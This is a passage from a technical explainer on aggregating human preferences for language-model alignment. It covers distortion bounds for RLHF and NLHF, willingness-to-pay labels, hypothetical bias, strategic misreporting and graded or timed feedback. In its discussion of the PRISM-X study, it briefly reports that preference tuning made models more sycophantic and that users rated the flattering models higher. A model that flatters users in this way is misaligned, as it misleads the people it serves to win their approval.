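| 19% | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 15% | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 66% | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average utility | 0.264 | 0.190 | 0.081 |

Response a beats b 50.2% of the time and beats c 58% of the time, so NLHF would always give a. But c beats b 50.5% of the time, slightly more often than a does. If b makes up 98% of the sampled responses and the others 1% each, the reward model's scores depend almost entirely on how well each response does against b, so c scores highest. Training on these scores would yield less than a third of a's average utility.

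### Why RLHF can do worse near the starting model

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model can make the loss much larger. A response that the reward model scores correctly may be out of reach, so that training has to choose between responses that it scores badly. Here is a population with β = 5, again adapted from Gölz and colleagues:

| Share of people | Response a | Response b | Response c |
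|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.194 | 0.030 | 0.970 |

Response c beats the others nearly every time. The majority slightly prefers a to b, but both are so far below c that this preference hardly affects how often each loses to c. The minority likes b strongly, which has a larger effect, so b beats c 3.6% of the time and a beats c 3.2%. If c makes up 99% of the sampled responses, the reward model ranks c first, b second and a last, although people prefer a to b in 71% of direct comparisons.

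Without a penalty, the mistake about a and b would do no harm, because training would produce c. But suppose the starting model gives a and b equally often and almost never gives c. With a suitable penalty, training can move freely between a and b but cannot make c common. Training then favors b, and the average utility is 0.030, when a policy with 6.5 times that utility (0.194) was achievable. NLHF compares the feasible policies with each other, so it would favor a.

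Gölz and colleagues prove that the ratio can grow exponentially with β. In their version of the example, the ratio is about 220 at β = 10, while the distortion of NLHF is 5.

These cases require an extreme mismatch between the data and the starting model. At β = 10, the proof uses about 88,000 responses like c for each a and b. The starting model must also be extremely unlikely to give c. The simpler version of the proof limits how far training can move the model to a KL divergence of log 2. Under that limit, c could still reach 1% of the trained model's answers unless its starting probability was below about 3 × 10⁻³³. A whole type of answer is rarely that improbable, though one exact wording of a long answer easily can be.

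A milder mismatch is plausible whenever developers reuse comparisons of another model's responses. The worst cases may disappear if developers instead compare responses from their own starting model. Gölz and colleagues left this question open, but *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) reports a result by Kazusato Oko and colleagues, including Haghtalab, that answers it. If developers draw both responses in each pair independently from the starting model and cap extreme rewards before training, the distortion of RLHF grows only in proportion to β, as it does for NLHF.

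Gölz and colleagues show that without this independence, the distortion of RLHF has no upper bound at any β if some pairs of responses are compared more often than chance would produce.

### What the bounds mean for leaderboards

Arena's leaderboard fits the Bradley-Terry formula to votes on whole models, so Gölz and colleagues apply the same bounds to it. Here, each voter is a person with a particular prompt, and the options are the competing models. A model's average utility is how useful it is to a random visitor with a random prompt.

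The earlier example with one medical question and eleven everyday ones comes close to the limit for two models. Model B narrowly wins the vote, but its advantages total 2.2 and model A's total 100, a ratio of about 45. If we rescale the utilities to run from 0 to 1, β rises from 1 to 100, which makes the limit 50.

A site with many models can do worse than this, because the choice of opponents also affects the scores. Gölz and colleagues warn that when some models appear more often than others, the gap between the top-ranked model and the most useful one could in theory be unlimited, although Arena should reduce this risk by giving frequent pairings less weight. They ask whether another rule, such as the maximal lottery or counting how many rivals each model beats, would be more reliable, but do not test any on real votes.

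This shows how far the top model on the leaderboard could fall short of the best model without our being able to tell from the votes. It is not evidence that the top model is poor.

### Can every group get the same guarantee?

NLHF's guarantee concerns the average over everyone, so a small group may get a much worse result than it could have. Sometimes no single policy can avoid this. In an example from Brodkey and colleagues, half the users value only the first of two responses and the other half value only the second. Any policy that treats all users alike has an average utility of 0.5, while a policy that is given each user's type can reach 1.

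If the groups don't overlap, a developer can run NLHF separately for each. But groups can overlap. A retired nurse may be both "over 65" and "medically trained", yet gets only one answer. Training separately for every combination of K groups would take up to 2ᴷ runs, and most combinations would have very little data.

GLHF (Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback), an algorithm that Brodkey and colleagues published in October 2026, keeps one policy and one weight per group. It serves each user a weighted blend of the policies of all the user's groups. After each comparison, it updates those groups' policies and weights. The final policy averages the blends from all rounds of training.

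They prove that, with enough comparisons, no fixed policy can beat the result by a noticeable margin within any of the groups. By the same inequality as before, each group then gets the NLHF guarantee relative to the best single policy for that group. The number of comparisons required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, K, but halving the size of a group doubles the number of comparisons it needs.

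The guarantee improves if a group's members agree. Let R be the average utility that the group would lose if every member got the group's best single policy instead of a personal favorite. At β = 5, the group's loss from learning from comparisons is at most 1.53 × R, apart from sampling error. If all members have the same favorite and training can produce it, R and the loss are both zero.

The developer must choose the groups in advance and know which of them each user belongs to. The guarantee does not cover groups the developer leaves out.

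### Are typical losses this large?

Brodkey and colleagues also measured distortion on data where the utilities are known. In one study, 3,369 people had rated four coffees. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas, from which the researchers assembled 1,497 simulated respondents. The learning methods used one comparison per respondent and none of the ratings. The higher-rated option always won the comparison, with ties broken at random, so β and the worst-case bound were both infinite.

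| Method | Coffee, worst-off group | Answers, worst-off group |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without separate groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Choosing at random | 1.12 | 1.74 |

The methods that learned from comparisons lost much less than the theory allows, even for the group that did worst. But the tests left little room for large losses, because they had only four or six options and every policy, including the best policy used as the benchmark, could move only so far from choosing at random. In the coffee study, choosing at random had a distortion of only 1.12, lower than NLHF's. The population-wide methods raised average utility but made several groups worse off. The results show that small losses are possible on real ratings, but not that they are usual for language models.

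Gölz and colleagues consider even the worst case fairly mild. If people pick a response worth 0 over a response worth 1 in 1% of comparisons between the two, β is about 4.6 and the distortion of NLHF is at most 2.34. This limit depends on the assumed 1%. If people made this mistake once in 10,000 comparisons, β would be 9.2 and the limit would be 4.6.

The ratio can also be large when the difference is small. In the population with one special response, the ratio gets closest to its limit when both averages are near zero. If the majority values the other responses at 0.01 instead of 0.1, and the minority shrinks to 2.5% so that every vote stays even, the averages are 0.025 and 0.010. The ratio is 2.53, but the loss is only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1.

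The ratio also depends on what counts as zero, which comparisons can't determine. Adding 1 to every utility in the original version would leave all choices unchanged but lower the ratio from 2.5 to 1.11. Zero is not even a natural lower limit, since a dangerous medical answer may be worse than no answer. Distortion is therefore useful for comparing methods under the same assumptions, but a poor measure of how much harm a wrong choice would do.

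The guarantees also largely leave out the tradeoffs between prompts in Whitfill and Slocum's theorem. Gölz and colleagues analyze training one prompt at a time and assume that the model can give its best response to each prompt separately. Their inequality can cover many prompts together, as in the leaderboard example, but only if every prompt has the same β on a common scale of utility. If annotators are less consistent on medical questions than on questions of style, the bound no longer applies, and a difference of any size could again go undetected in the labels. The labels in Whitfill and Slocum's proof are error-free, which makes both β and the bound infinite.

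## Does asking how much better a response is solve the problem?

The clinic and the publisher would choose the same responses but would not pay the same amounts for them. The clinic would pay $100 to replace the dangerous medical answer with the accurate one and 20 cents for the better style. The publisher would pay 10 cents for the accurate medical answer and 20 cents for the better style. Whitfill and Slocum therefore propose asking annotators for their willingness to pay, which is the most money they would give to get the better of two responses instead of the worse. Because these amounts are all in dollars, they share a common scale across prompts, which pairwise comparisons lack.

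### From amounts to a model

Each record now holds a prompt xᵢ, two responses yᵢ and yᵢ′, and the amount wᵢ that someone would pay to move from yᵢ to yᵢ′. The developer fits a reward model by least squares,

$$\hat r\in\arg\min_{r}\sum_i\big(r(x_i,y_i')-r(x_i,y_i)-w_i\big)^2,$$

and then picks the feasible model with the highest total reward. If several people name different amounts for the same pair, the best fit is their mean, so random errors tend to cancel. The mean also handles disagreement better than a vote does. In the earlier divided population, 70% of people would pay 1.77 for response y and 30% would pay 5.29 for response z. If a dollar is worth the same to all of them, the fit puts y behind by 0.35, which is correct, although y wins 60% of the votes.

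Whitfill and Slocum's Theorem 4.2 states that if the data cover every prompt and every pair of responses, this procedure selects the developer's most preferred feasible model. The theorem holds for every feasible set and every preference that satisfies the four axioms behind their impossibility result. Under those axioms, the value of a model is a sum of rewards r(x, y) over prompts. If utility is linear in money, the amount someone is willing to pay for the better of two responses equals the difference between their rewards. The fitted rewards then differ from the true ones only by a constant for each prompt, which does not affect the ranking of models.

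If annotators could say exactly how much better one response is than another, they would not need to compare every pair, because the differences add up. With ten responses to a prompt, measuring how nine of them differ from the tenth is enough to calculate the differences between all 45 pairs.

There is also a version without a separate reward model, which we can call cardinal DPO:

$$\min_{\pi}\sum_i\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_i'\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i'\mid x_i)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x_i)}-w_i\right)^2.$$

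In ordinary DPO, the loss for a pair keeps falling as the gap between winner and loser widens, but here it is lowest when the gap equals the stated amount. Training on the true gaps would therefore produce the best policy in the earlier calculation with one medical and one style prompt.

### What the guarantee assumes

Money measures utility accurately only if each dollar matters as much as the last. Suppose a labeler has $1,000 to spend and the utility of money is its logarithm. The labeler would then pay up to $95 for an improvement that adds 0.1 units of utility, and up to $865 for one that adds 2 units. The second improvement adds 20 times as much utility, but the labeler would pay only about nine times as much for it. The distortion is negligible when the amounts are small relative to a person's means, and most severe for the life-and-death cases that motivate the method.

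*Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) raises a related concern about the payment a person would accept to switch to the option they did not choose. When the payment is measured in money instead of utility, the curvature of utility can reverse an ordering based on these payments, especially when the amounts are small.

The amounts must also reflect the developer's preferences. A hired labeler who has no use for an answer about drug doses must imagine what it is worth, and the clinic and the publisher would want that labeler to imagine different values. The labeler also values one response on one occasion, so a developer would have to multiply the amounts by how often such requests appear in usage logs.

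No dataset covers every prompt, so a network trained on amounts has to generalize, just as one trained on comparisons does. The guarantee still requires the independence axiom.

### Five labelers and 25,000 amounts

To try the idea, Whitfill and Slocum built CardinalPrefs, a public dataset of over 25,000 judgments on responses from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's HH data. Five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers experienced in such work, ranked the responses and typed in the most they would spend to get the better one. They reported that this took about 6–10% longer than only choosing the better response.

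The labelers did not pay anything. The researchers also tried giving one reference improvement a value of 1 and asking for other values relative to it. They kept both kinds of answer, so some of the data are not in money. The paper's opening illustration describes amounts drawn from a fixed budget across all prompts, which would have forced labelers to weigh prompts against each other. But the instructions in the appendix mention no budget, and the conclusion lists budgets as future work.

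On a small separate set, the labelers agreed about 67% of the time, compared with the 73% that Ouyang and colleagues reported for ordinary comparisons. The paper does not explain whether they agreed on which response was better or on how much better it was. Labelers earned about $15 an hour plus bonuses for agreeing with each other, which may have encouraged them to guess the most common answer instead of giving their own. Only one labeler rated how much better the preferred response was for each pair in the training data, so that person's errors on the pair are not averaged out.

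Because labelers use different scales, Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation. They justify this by noting that multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves a preference unchanged, but that holds only if the constant is the same for every prompt. Suppose one labeler sees only medical pairs and names $50, $100 and $150, while another sees only style pairs and names 5, 10 and 15 cents. Dividing makes the two sets of amounts identical, which removes the information about which prompts matter more. Assigning pairs to labelers at random would largely prevent this.

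The researchers drew two records at random, one from the high amounts and one from the low. In the first, worth 6.34, the preferred response lists common data structures and the other consists only of "#NAME?". In the second, worth 0.13, both responses explain the term "nuclear family" and the preferred one is more formal. The labeler was clearly right to value the first improvement more. But "#NAME?" is a spreadsheet error message, so the largest differences in the data may partly reflect faults in processing the text.

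Whitfill and Slocum also use the labels as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. They argue that the model implies a logistic distribution of amounts, but the labeled amounts form a single, sharper peak with tails that fall off faster. This argument is weak because the Bradley-Terry formula describes how often a response wins given a particular utility difference and does not specify how utility differences are distributed across thousands of pairs.

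Their other test compared the reward differences implied by each trained model with the amounts in held-out data. The mean squared error was 56% lower for cardinal DPO than for DPO. They take this as a sign that the amounts contain real information, reasoning that pure noise would have left the errors similar. However, cardinal DPO was trained to minimize exactly this error, and DPO was not. Suppose the amounts were pure noise with a mean square of 1, and DPO's differences were unrelated to them with a mean square of 1.27. DPO's error would be 2.27. A model that always predicted a difference of zero would have an error of 1, which is also 56% lower. Including such a model in the comparison would have shown whether the amounts contain real information.

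### Do the amounts predict which model people prefer?

In the most informative experiment, labelers compared whole models. The two models in each test differed on only three prompts, so a person could judge them together. For each prompt, labelers chose the response they preferred and said how much better it was. They then chose between the two models. DPO and cardinal DPO each set θ, the first model's share in a mixture of the two, starting from an even split.

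With only one number to adjust, both methods reduce to simple rules. Let k be the number of prompts on which the first model wins, and let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the amounts in its favor, which are negative where it loses. If each model always gives the same response to a prompt, the solutions are

$$\lambda\log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}=\log\frac{k}{3-k}\quad\text{(DPO)},\qquad \lambda\log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}=\frac{w_1+w_2+w_3}{3}\quad\text{(cardinal DPO)}.$$

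DPO favors the model that wins on at least two prompts, and cardinal DPO favors the one with the higher total amount. The experiment therefore tests, without a neural network, whether adding up amounts predicts people's overall preferences better than counting wins.

Cardinal DPO, which adds up the amounts, favored the model that the labeler preferred in 90.3% of 401 tests, compared with 83.3% for DPO. In the 48 tests where the two methods disagreed, cardinal DPO was right 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%. These percentages add up to more than 100% because Whitfill and Slocum counted both methods as correct when the labeler was indifferent. They imply 12 such ties, 32 tests in which only cardinal DPO was right, and 4 in which only DPO was.

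This is good evidence that people can use amounts to express information about tradeoffs that choices lack. Counting wins gave the same answer in 353 of the 401 tests, so the extra information changed the answer in 48. The result may be somewhat inflated because the researchers piloted several ways of setting up the labeling and expanded the one that looked promising. Labelers who had just priced three differences may also have added up the prices when they chose between the models.

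In a larger study, *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people to put a price on whole models. The 530 participants, from 52 countries, talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was a standard Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers tuned the second on preferences pooled from many people, and the third on both pooled preferences and the participant's own earlier ones. The fourth had a description of the participant in its prompt. In each of four rounds, participants chose the best of four first responses, continued all four conversations for at least two minutes, then ranked and rated the models and bid between $0 and $10 for a weekly subscription to each.

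The bids followed a procedure that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published in 1964. The seller's price does not depend on the bid, and the buyer gets the product at that price if the bid is at least as high. The best strategy is to bid one's true value, because a lower bid risks missing a good deal and a higher bid risks a bad one. The instructions described a real sale, but Kirk and colleagues call the procedure hypothetical. At the end, they told participants that they could not provide any subscriptions.

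| Model | Chosen as best first response | Average bid compared with the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the individual | 31.8% | +$0.43 |
| Tuned on pooled preferences | 28.5% | +$0.33 |
| Standard | 22.0% | – |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% | −$0.22 |

The models ranked in the same order by bids as by choices between first responses, and the top model by bid was also the top model by rating 72.3% of the time. People's bids for whole models therefore seem meaningful, even though the average bid was $2.96 and 18% of bids were zero. Participants bid about 50 cents less for each of the two comprehension questions about the sale price they answered correctly, but adjusting for this did not change the differences between models.

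The study cannot show whether bids are better than choices, because both ranked the models in the same order. The difference would matter for a model that won most comparisons but failed badly on a few important ones, and the study included no such model. It does show a limit of asking users how much they would pay. Tuning made the models more sycophantic, and participants rated more sycophantic models higher even after the researchers adjusted for length. If users would also pay more for flattery, their bids would accurately measure something that a developer may not want to maximize.

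### Does training on amounts produce a better model?

Choosing between two finished models is easier than training one. In their second experiment, Whitfill and Slocum used a reward model as a simulated person whose utilities they knew exactly. It scored pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, a large public dataset. The data for DPO showed only which response in each pair scored higher, while the data for cardinal DPO also showed by how much. They then used each method to tune a version of Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and scored the results with the reward model.

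Cardinal DPO improved the average score over the starting model by 50% more than DPO did. It ranked pairs with small differences about as well as DPO and pairs with large differences clearly better, as the theory predicts. It also did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that asking how much better a response is would be worthwhile even if a developer could afford only a tenth as many labels. The training-step figures support a seventh instead of a tenth, and only for labels without errors. Labels from people who agree two-thirds of the time would be much less efficient.

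The paper is also unclear about whose utilities the experiment simulated. The main text describes an existing reward model, while the appendix describes a version further trained on CardinalPrefs. In either case, the researchers used the same reward model to produce the labels and score the outcome. The experiment shows that knowing the true size of a difference helps, but not that people can report that size.

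The third experiment repeated the training with the real amounts from CardinalPrefs. Every row of the table except the last shows how often each tuned model's implied rewards ranked a held-out pair in the same order as the labeler did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the importance of each difference and classified it as substance or style.

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
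| Weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Substantive differences only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences in style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, since cardinal DPO gains on important pairs and loses on style. But both methods ranked the pairs barely better than chance overall, and worse than chance when the differences were substantive. The two style percentages equal six-ninths and five-ninths, so they may come from as few as nine pairs, in which case the methods differed on only one. The paper gives margins of error only for the first experiment.

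The Arena-Hard figures come from comparisons with GPT-4's answers. The rise from 3.8% to 5.9% is a relative gain of 55%, but on the test's 500 prompts it is equivalent to about 30 wins instead of 19. If each prompt were a simple win or loss, chance would produce a gap of that size about one time in eight. On three benchmarks with objectively correct answers, the two methods scored within half a percentage point of each other.

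The results also depend heavily on the penalty weight λ:

| λ | DPO, all pairs | Cardinal DPO, all pairs | DPO, weighted by amount | Cardinal DPO, weighted by amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 65.0% | 47.2% | 75.6% |
| 0.1 | 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| 0.25 | 34.0% | 34.0% | 22.8% | 28.2% |

Whitfill and Slocum describe cardinal DPO as robust because it does at least as well as DPO at every setting, but its advantage on weighted pairs ranges from 4 to 28 percentage points. At λ = 0.25, both methods get two-thirds of the pairs wrong, which is hard to explain unless something went wrong in the training or the test. The researchers chose λ = 0.1 for their main results because they found it improved performance, yet cardinal DPO ranks pairs much better at λ = 0.01.

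These experiments make the method worth trying at a larger scale but do not show that it works there. As of December 2026, there seems to be no independent replication and no other work that trains on CardinalPrefs. Later research on preference strength has studied signals other than money, such as response times (Kaufmann and colleagues) and graded labels (Khorasani and colleagues).

### Would people really pay what they say?

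People often name higher amounts when they do not have to pay, which economists call hypothetical bias. Whitfill and Slocum consider it a minor problem and cite *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, by Murphy, Allen and colleagues. That analysis covered 28 studies with 83 pairs of stated and actual amounts. The median ratio of stated to actual amounts was 1.35, but a few very large overstatements raised the mean to 2.60.

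Uniform exaggeration would do no harm. If everyone doubled every amount, the tradeoffs between prompts would stay the same. But the main conclusion of Murphy and colleagues is that the bias grows with the stated amount, and this can change which model looks best. Their simplest regression predicts the following for the median and mean stated amounts in their data:

| | Stated amount | Predicted actual amount |
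|---|---|---|
| One large improvement | $26.55 | $10.24 |
| One small improvement | $7.18 | $3.89 |
| Three small improvements | $21.54 | $11.67 |

A developer who relied on the stated amounts would choose the one large improvement, although people would actually pay more for the three small ones. The exact figures depend on which regression is used. A fuller version predicts almost no bias at $10 and a factor of two at $32.50, but the bias still grows with the amount.

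Later reviews also find that people overstate what they would pay, but by different amounts. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, analyzed 77 studies and found an average overstatement of 21%, again larger for more valuable products. They also found that asking people directly was more accurate than inferring amounts from choices between products with different prices, which supports the decision to ask directly in CardinalPrefs. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which covers 462 observations from 87 studies, finds that people overstate by a factor of two. Researchers can reduce the overstatement, for example by warning respondents about it beforehand or by adjusting for how certain they are.

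A single average cannot show how badly tradeoffs are distorted. *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* similarly argues that, in experiments, the usual measures of the bias show how far off the stated values are, but not how biased the differences between experimental conditions are. A developer needs to know whether people exaggerate more on medical prompts than on style prompts, and the studies of consumer goods and environmental benefits cannot show that.

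### Whose money counts?

When a single developer states the amounts for every prompt, differences in income can't affect the result. But when several people's amounts are averaged, those with more money get more influence. Suppose Ana would pay $10 for one response and Ben would pay $4 for the other. The average favors Ana's choice. But if Ana is so much richer that an extra dollar matters only a fifth as much to her as to Ben, then $10 matters to her only as much as $2 does to him, so Ben has more at stake.

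In *PRISM-X*, some people bid much more than others. After allowing for the model, the topic and any errors, 62% of the remaining variation in bids was between people, compared with 23% for ratings. The standard deviation between people was about $1.93, more than four times the premium for the most popular model. Kirk and colleagues could still detect the premium because everyone bid on all four models.

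Dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation reduces the influence of income, but it also removes real differences in how much people care. Someone whose health depends on the answers would get the same spread of amounts as someone with only a mild interest in them. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) shows that another adjustment, converting everyone's welfare into money at the same reference prices, may also fail to make the results comparable between people, and that adding them up can reverse the correct judgment. Choosing a scale for each person is therefore still partly an ethical decision, as choosing Harsanyi's weights was.

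People who will use the finished model also have a reason to exaggerate. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, studied training that maximizes the sum of several groups' reported rewards, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They proved that if a group gives every response some positive value but likes some more than others, it can always gain by understating the value of its least favorite response.

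In an invented example, group 1 values response a at 1 and response b at 0.5, while group 2 values them at 0.2 and 1. The two responses start out equally likely, and λ is 1. Group 1 can gain by reporting that b is worthless:

| | How often the model gives a | Value to group 1 | Value to group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups are honest | 43% | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Group 1 exaggerates | 55% | 0.77 | 0.56 |

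Group 2 loses more than group 1 gains. Sun and colleagues required each group's highest reward to be 1, or its rewards to sum to 1. Stated amounts of money have no such limit, so people could exaggerate much more.

Labelers can also gain by misreporting when a method uses comparisons. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example in which the method picks the response that is best for the worst-off labeler. Response a is worth 0.5 to both labelers, and response b is worth 0.75 to the first but only 0.375 to the second. The method picks a if both answer honestly, but the first labeler can get b by misreporting. Still, a labeler can exaggerate in a single comparison only by naming the wrong winner, whereas a labeler asked for an amount can misstate it by any factor.

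Hired labelers who will never use the model have little reason to misreport how strongly they prefer a response. For groups that will use it, Sun and colleagues show that suitable payments make honesty the best strategy, whatever the others report. The payments adapt a standard auction design in which each participant pays for the loss its report causes the others. Charging people would also discourage the careless overstatement found in hypothetical surveys, but it would make differences in income matter even more, since a group could influence the model only as far as it could afford to.

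## What other information would settle the tradeoffs?

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem covers comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. Other comparisons are also ordinal, meaning each answer shows only which option is better, but some can reveal how a developer weighs one prompt against another.

The clinic values the accurate medical response at 100 and the better style at 0.2. It would therefore be indifferent between the better style for certain and a 0.2% chance of the accurate medical response, since both are worth 0.2. This indifference shows that it values the medical improvement 1/0.002 = 500 times as much as the improvement in style. Asking whether they would give up the better style for a 1% chance of the accurate medical response is enough to distinguish the clinic from the publisher. The clinic would take the chance, which is worth 1 to it. The publisher values the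 medical improvement at 0.1, so the same chance is worth only 0.001 to it and it would choose the style.

Data can do any or all of three things: reveal how strong a preference is on one prompt, provide a common scale across prompts, and make one person's gains comparable with another's. The earlier lotteries between responses to a single prompt revealed only how strong a preference was on that prompt. Lotteries across prompts also provide the common scale. They don't make Ana's utilities comparable with Ben's, because no choice Ana makes for herself can do that.

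### How many lottery questions would it take?

The method comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, published in the 1940s. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) summarizes the result: a person maximizes expected utility exactly when their choices between lotteries satisfy four axioms. Whitfill and Slocum assume the same four axioms, so every developer their theorem covers could answer these questions consistently.

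If one improvement could be worth anything from one to a million times as much as another, each error-free answer would halve that range on a logarithmic scale, so five would narrow the ratio to within a factor of two. Estimating the 999 unknown ratios between 1,000 prompts would take about 5,000 answers. A developer who sorted the prompts into 50 kinds would need only about 245, but would have to assume that improvements of the same size matter equally within each kind.

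People make errors when they answer. Chen and Liu cite evidence that people repeat the same risky choice only 75–85% of the time. Their method estimates both a person's utilities and the noise in that person's answers, assuming the noise is the same for every choice. They tested it on a simulated investor choosing between sums of money, so the results do not show how well people could answer such questions about medical advice.

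People can also misjudge small probabilities. Someone who treats a 0.04% chance as if it were 0.2% would be indifferent between the better style and a 0.04% chance of the medical improvement, and we would conclude that the medical improvement is worth 2,500 improvements in style instead of 500. An intermediate improvement worth 25 improvements in style would help by replacing the small probability with two larger ones. The clinic would be indifferent between the better style and a 4% chance of the intermediate improvement, and between the intermediate improvement and a 5% chance of the medical one. Multiplying 4% by 5% gives the original 0.2%.

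### Choices between improvements and between models

Instead of choosing between lotteries, a developer could say which of two improvements on different prompts it would rather have. The clinic would choose the medical improvement and the publisher the better style, so their answers would also tell them apart. Kaufmann and colleagues call such judgments second-order preferences and note that, under reasonable assumptions, enough of them determine utilities up to a linear transformation.

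In 1964, the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed how to use choices between combinations to measure the size of improvements, in a theory called additive conjoint measurement. Suppose improving a medical response from m₀ to m₁ is exactly as good as improving the style of another response from s₀ to s₁. If we can then find a better style, s₂, so that moving from s₁ to s₂ is also exactly as good as that medical improvement, the two steps in style must be worth the same amount. Repeating this gives a scale of equal steps in style, measured in units of the medical improvement.

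Luce and Tukey proved that, under certain conditions, such choices between combinations of responses determine the value of each response, except for the size of the unit, which all prompts share, and a constant added to all the values for each prompt. Preferences between whole models leave exactly the same things undetermined. The conditions include having responses at every intermediate level of quality and being able to reproduce the ranking of combinations by giving each response a value and adding the values.

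Language models respond at random, which creates a complication. In the earlier travel-plan example, the value was V = f₁ + f₂ + γf₁f₂, and therefore

$$1+\gamma V=(1+\gamma f_1)(1+\gamma f_2).$$

When γ is positive, adding log(1 + γf₁) and log(1 + γf₂) therefore ranks fixed plans correctly, even though V itself is not a sum. A first half of quality 0.5 and one with an even chance of quality 0 or 1 give the same average V for any given second half. Yet when γ = 3, the average logarithm is 0.92 for the first and 0.69 for the second. A scale built from choices between fixed responses can therefore misjudge a model whose responses vary, unless V is a sum of separate values for each prompt.

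An ordinary comparison requires reading two responses, and a choice between improvements on two prompts requires reading four. A choice between two models requires reading six if they differ on three prompts and 200 if they differ on 100. Someone who reads all 200 still makes only one judgment about the combined weight of the 100 prompts, so learning the separate weights would take many such choices with different sets of prompts. Choosing between pairs of improvements therefore seems to require less reading, at least for prompts that people can judge separately. Whitfill and Slocum's experiment with three prompts suggests that people can also weigh small sets of responses together.

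### Why a five-point scale is not automatically cardinal

Many developers already ask annotators whether a response is "slightly better" or "much better". These grades have an order, but the numbers assigned to them are a convention. Suppose model A receives ratings of 5 and 2 on two prompts, and model B receives 4 and 4. Model B has the higher total, 8 to 7. If the top grade counted as 10 instead of 5, the grades would keep their order, but model A would have the higher total, 12 to 8.

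*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists several sets of numbers that developers have chosen by hand for grades of preference. For Llama 2, Meta tried adding 3, 2, 1 and 0 to the required reward gap for its four grades. Another method treats the grades as choice probabilities of 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, these imply utility differences of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6.

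Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn the boundaries between grades from the data, using a standard statistical method called ordinal regression. If s is the difference in reward between two responses and ζ_k is the boundary below grade k, then

$$P(\text{grade}\ge k)=\sigma(s-\zeta_k).$$

Suppose "slightly better" starts at 0.5 and "much better" at 2. A response with an advantage of 1 would be labeled "much better" 27% of the time and "slightly better" 35% of the time. With an advantage of 8, it would be labeled "much better" 99.8% of the time, and responses with larger advantages would get almost the same labels. Grades can therefore distinguish between larger advantages than ordinary choices can, but only up to a limit.

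On held-out data, the method predicted a grade within one level of the annotator's about 85% of the time. This test is lenient because predicting "better" counts as correct even if the annotator chose "slightly better" or "significantly better". The rewards also need some limit on their size, because if the model sorts every training example into the right grade, multiplying all rewards and boundaries by a constant above 1 can keep improving the fit.

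The most important assumption here is that the boundaries and the noise are the same for every prompt. An annotator may use one standard for calling a birthday greeting "much better" and another for medical advice. If we multiply the rewards, boundaries and noise on each prompt x by a positive factor a(x), the probability of each grade stays the same, so we cannot determine a(x) from the grades.

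Grades can also measure how many people would prefer a response, rather than how strongly they would prefer it. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. The lay summary of a later version of the paper uses 60%. Under either definition, avoiding a harmless spelling error that everyone notices would earn a response as high a grade as avoiding a deadly mistake.

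The method assumes that annotators' estimates are correct on average, like the 787 guesses of an ox's weight that Francis Galton reported in 1907, which averaged one pound below the true weight of 1,198 pounds. Under this assumption, grades make the data less noisy. If 80% of people prefer a response, a label of 0 or 1 has a variance of 0.16. Allowing ties, scored 0.5, can reduce this to 0.06. But Liu and colleagues also prove that all such scales have the same expected loss, so with unlimited data they would lead to the same reward model as ordinary comparisons.

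Developers sometimes train the reward model without the grades. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3 team collected four grades, then merged the top two and discarded the rest.

### What response times add

People tend to decide faster when one option is much better, so a developer could record how long each choice takes. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the drift-diffusion model from psychology. It describes a decision as a random walk that drifts toward the better option at a speed v, equal to the difference in utility. The person chooses when the walk reaches a boundary at b or −b. The better option wins with probability σ(2bv), as in the Bradley-Terry model, and the average decision time is

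$$\mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv).$$

With b = 1, raising the utility difference from 5 to 10 increases the win rate by less than 0.005 percentage points but halves the average decision time. So decision times can still help distinguish between strong preferences of different strengths when almost everyone picks the same response.

They can also help when annotators disagree. The united and divided populations described earlier both choose response y 60% of the time, although y is better on average only in the united one. With b = 0.5, which corresponds to β = 1, the drift-diffusion model predicts these average times (in arbitrary units):

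| Population | Time when choosing y | Time when choosing z |
|---|---|---|
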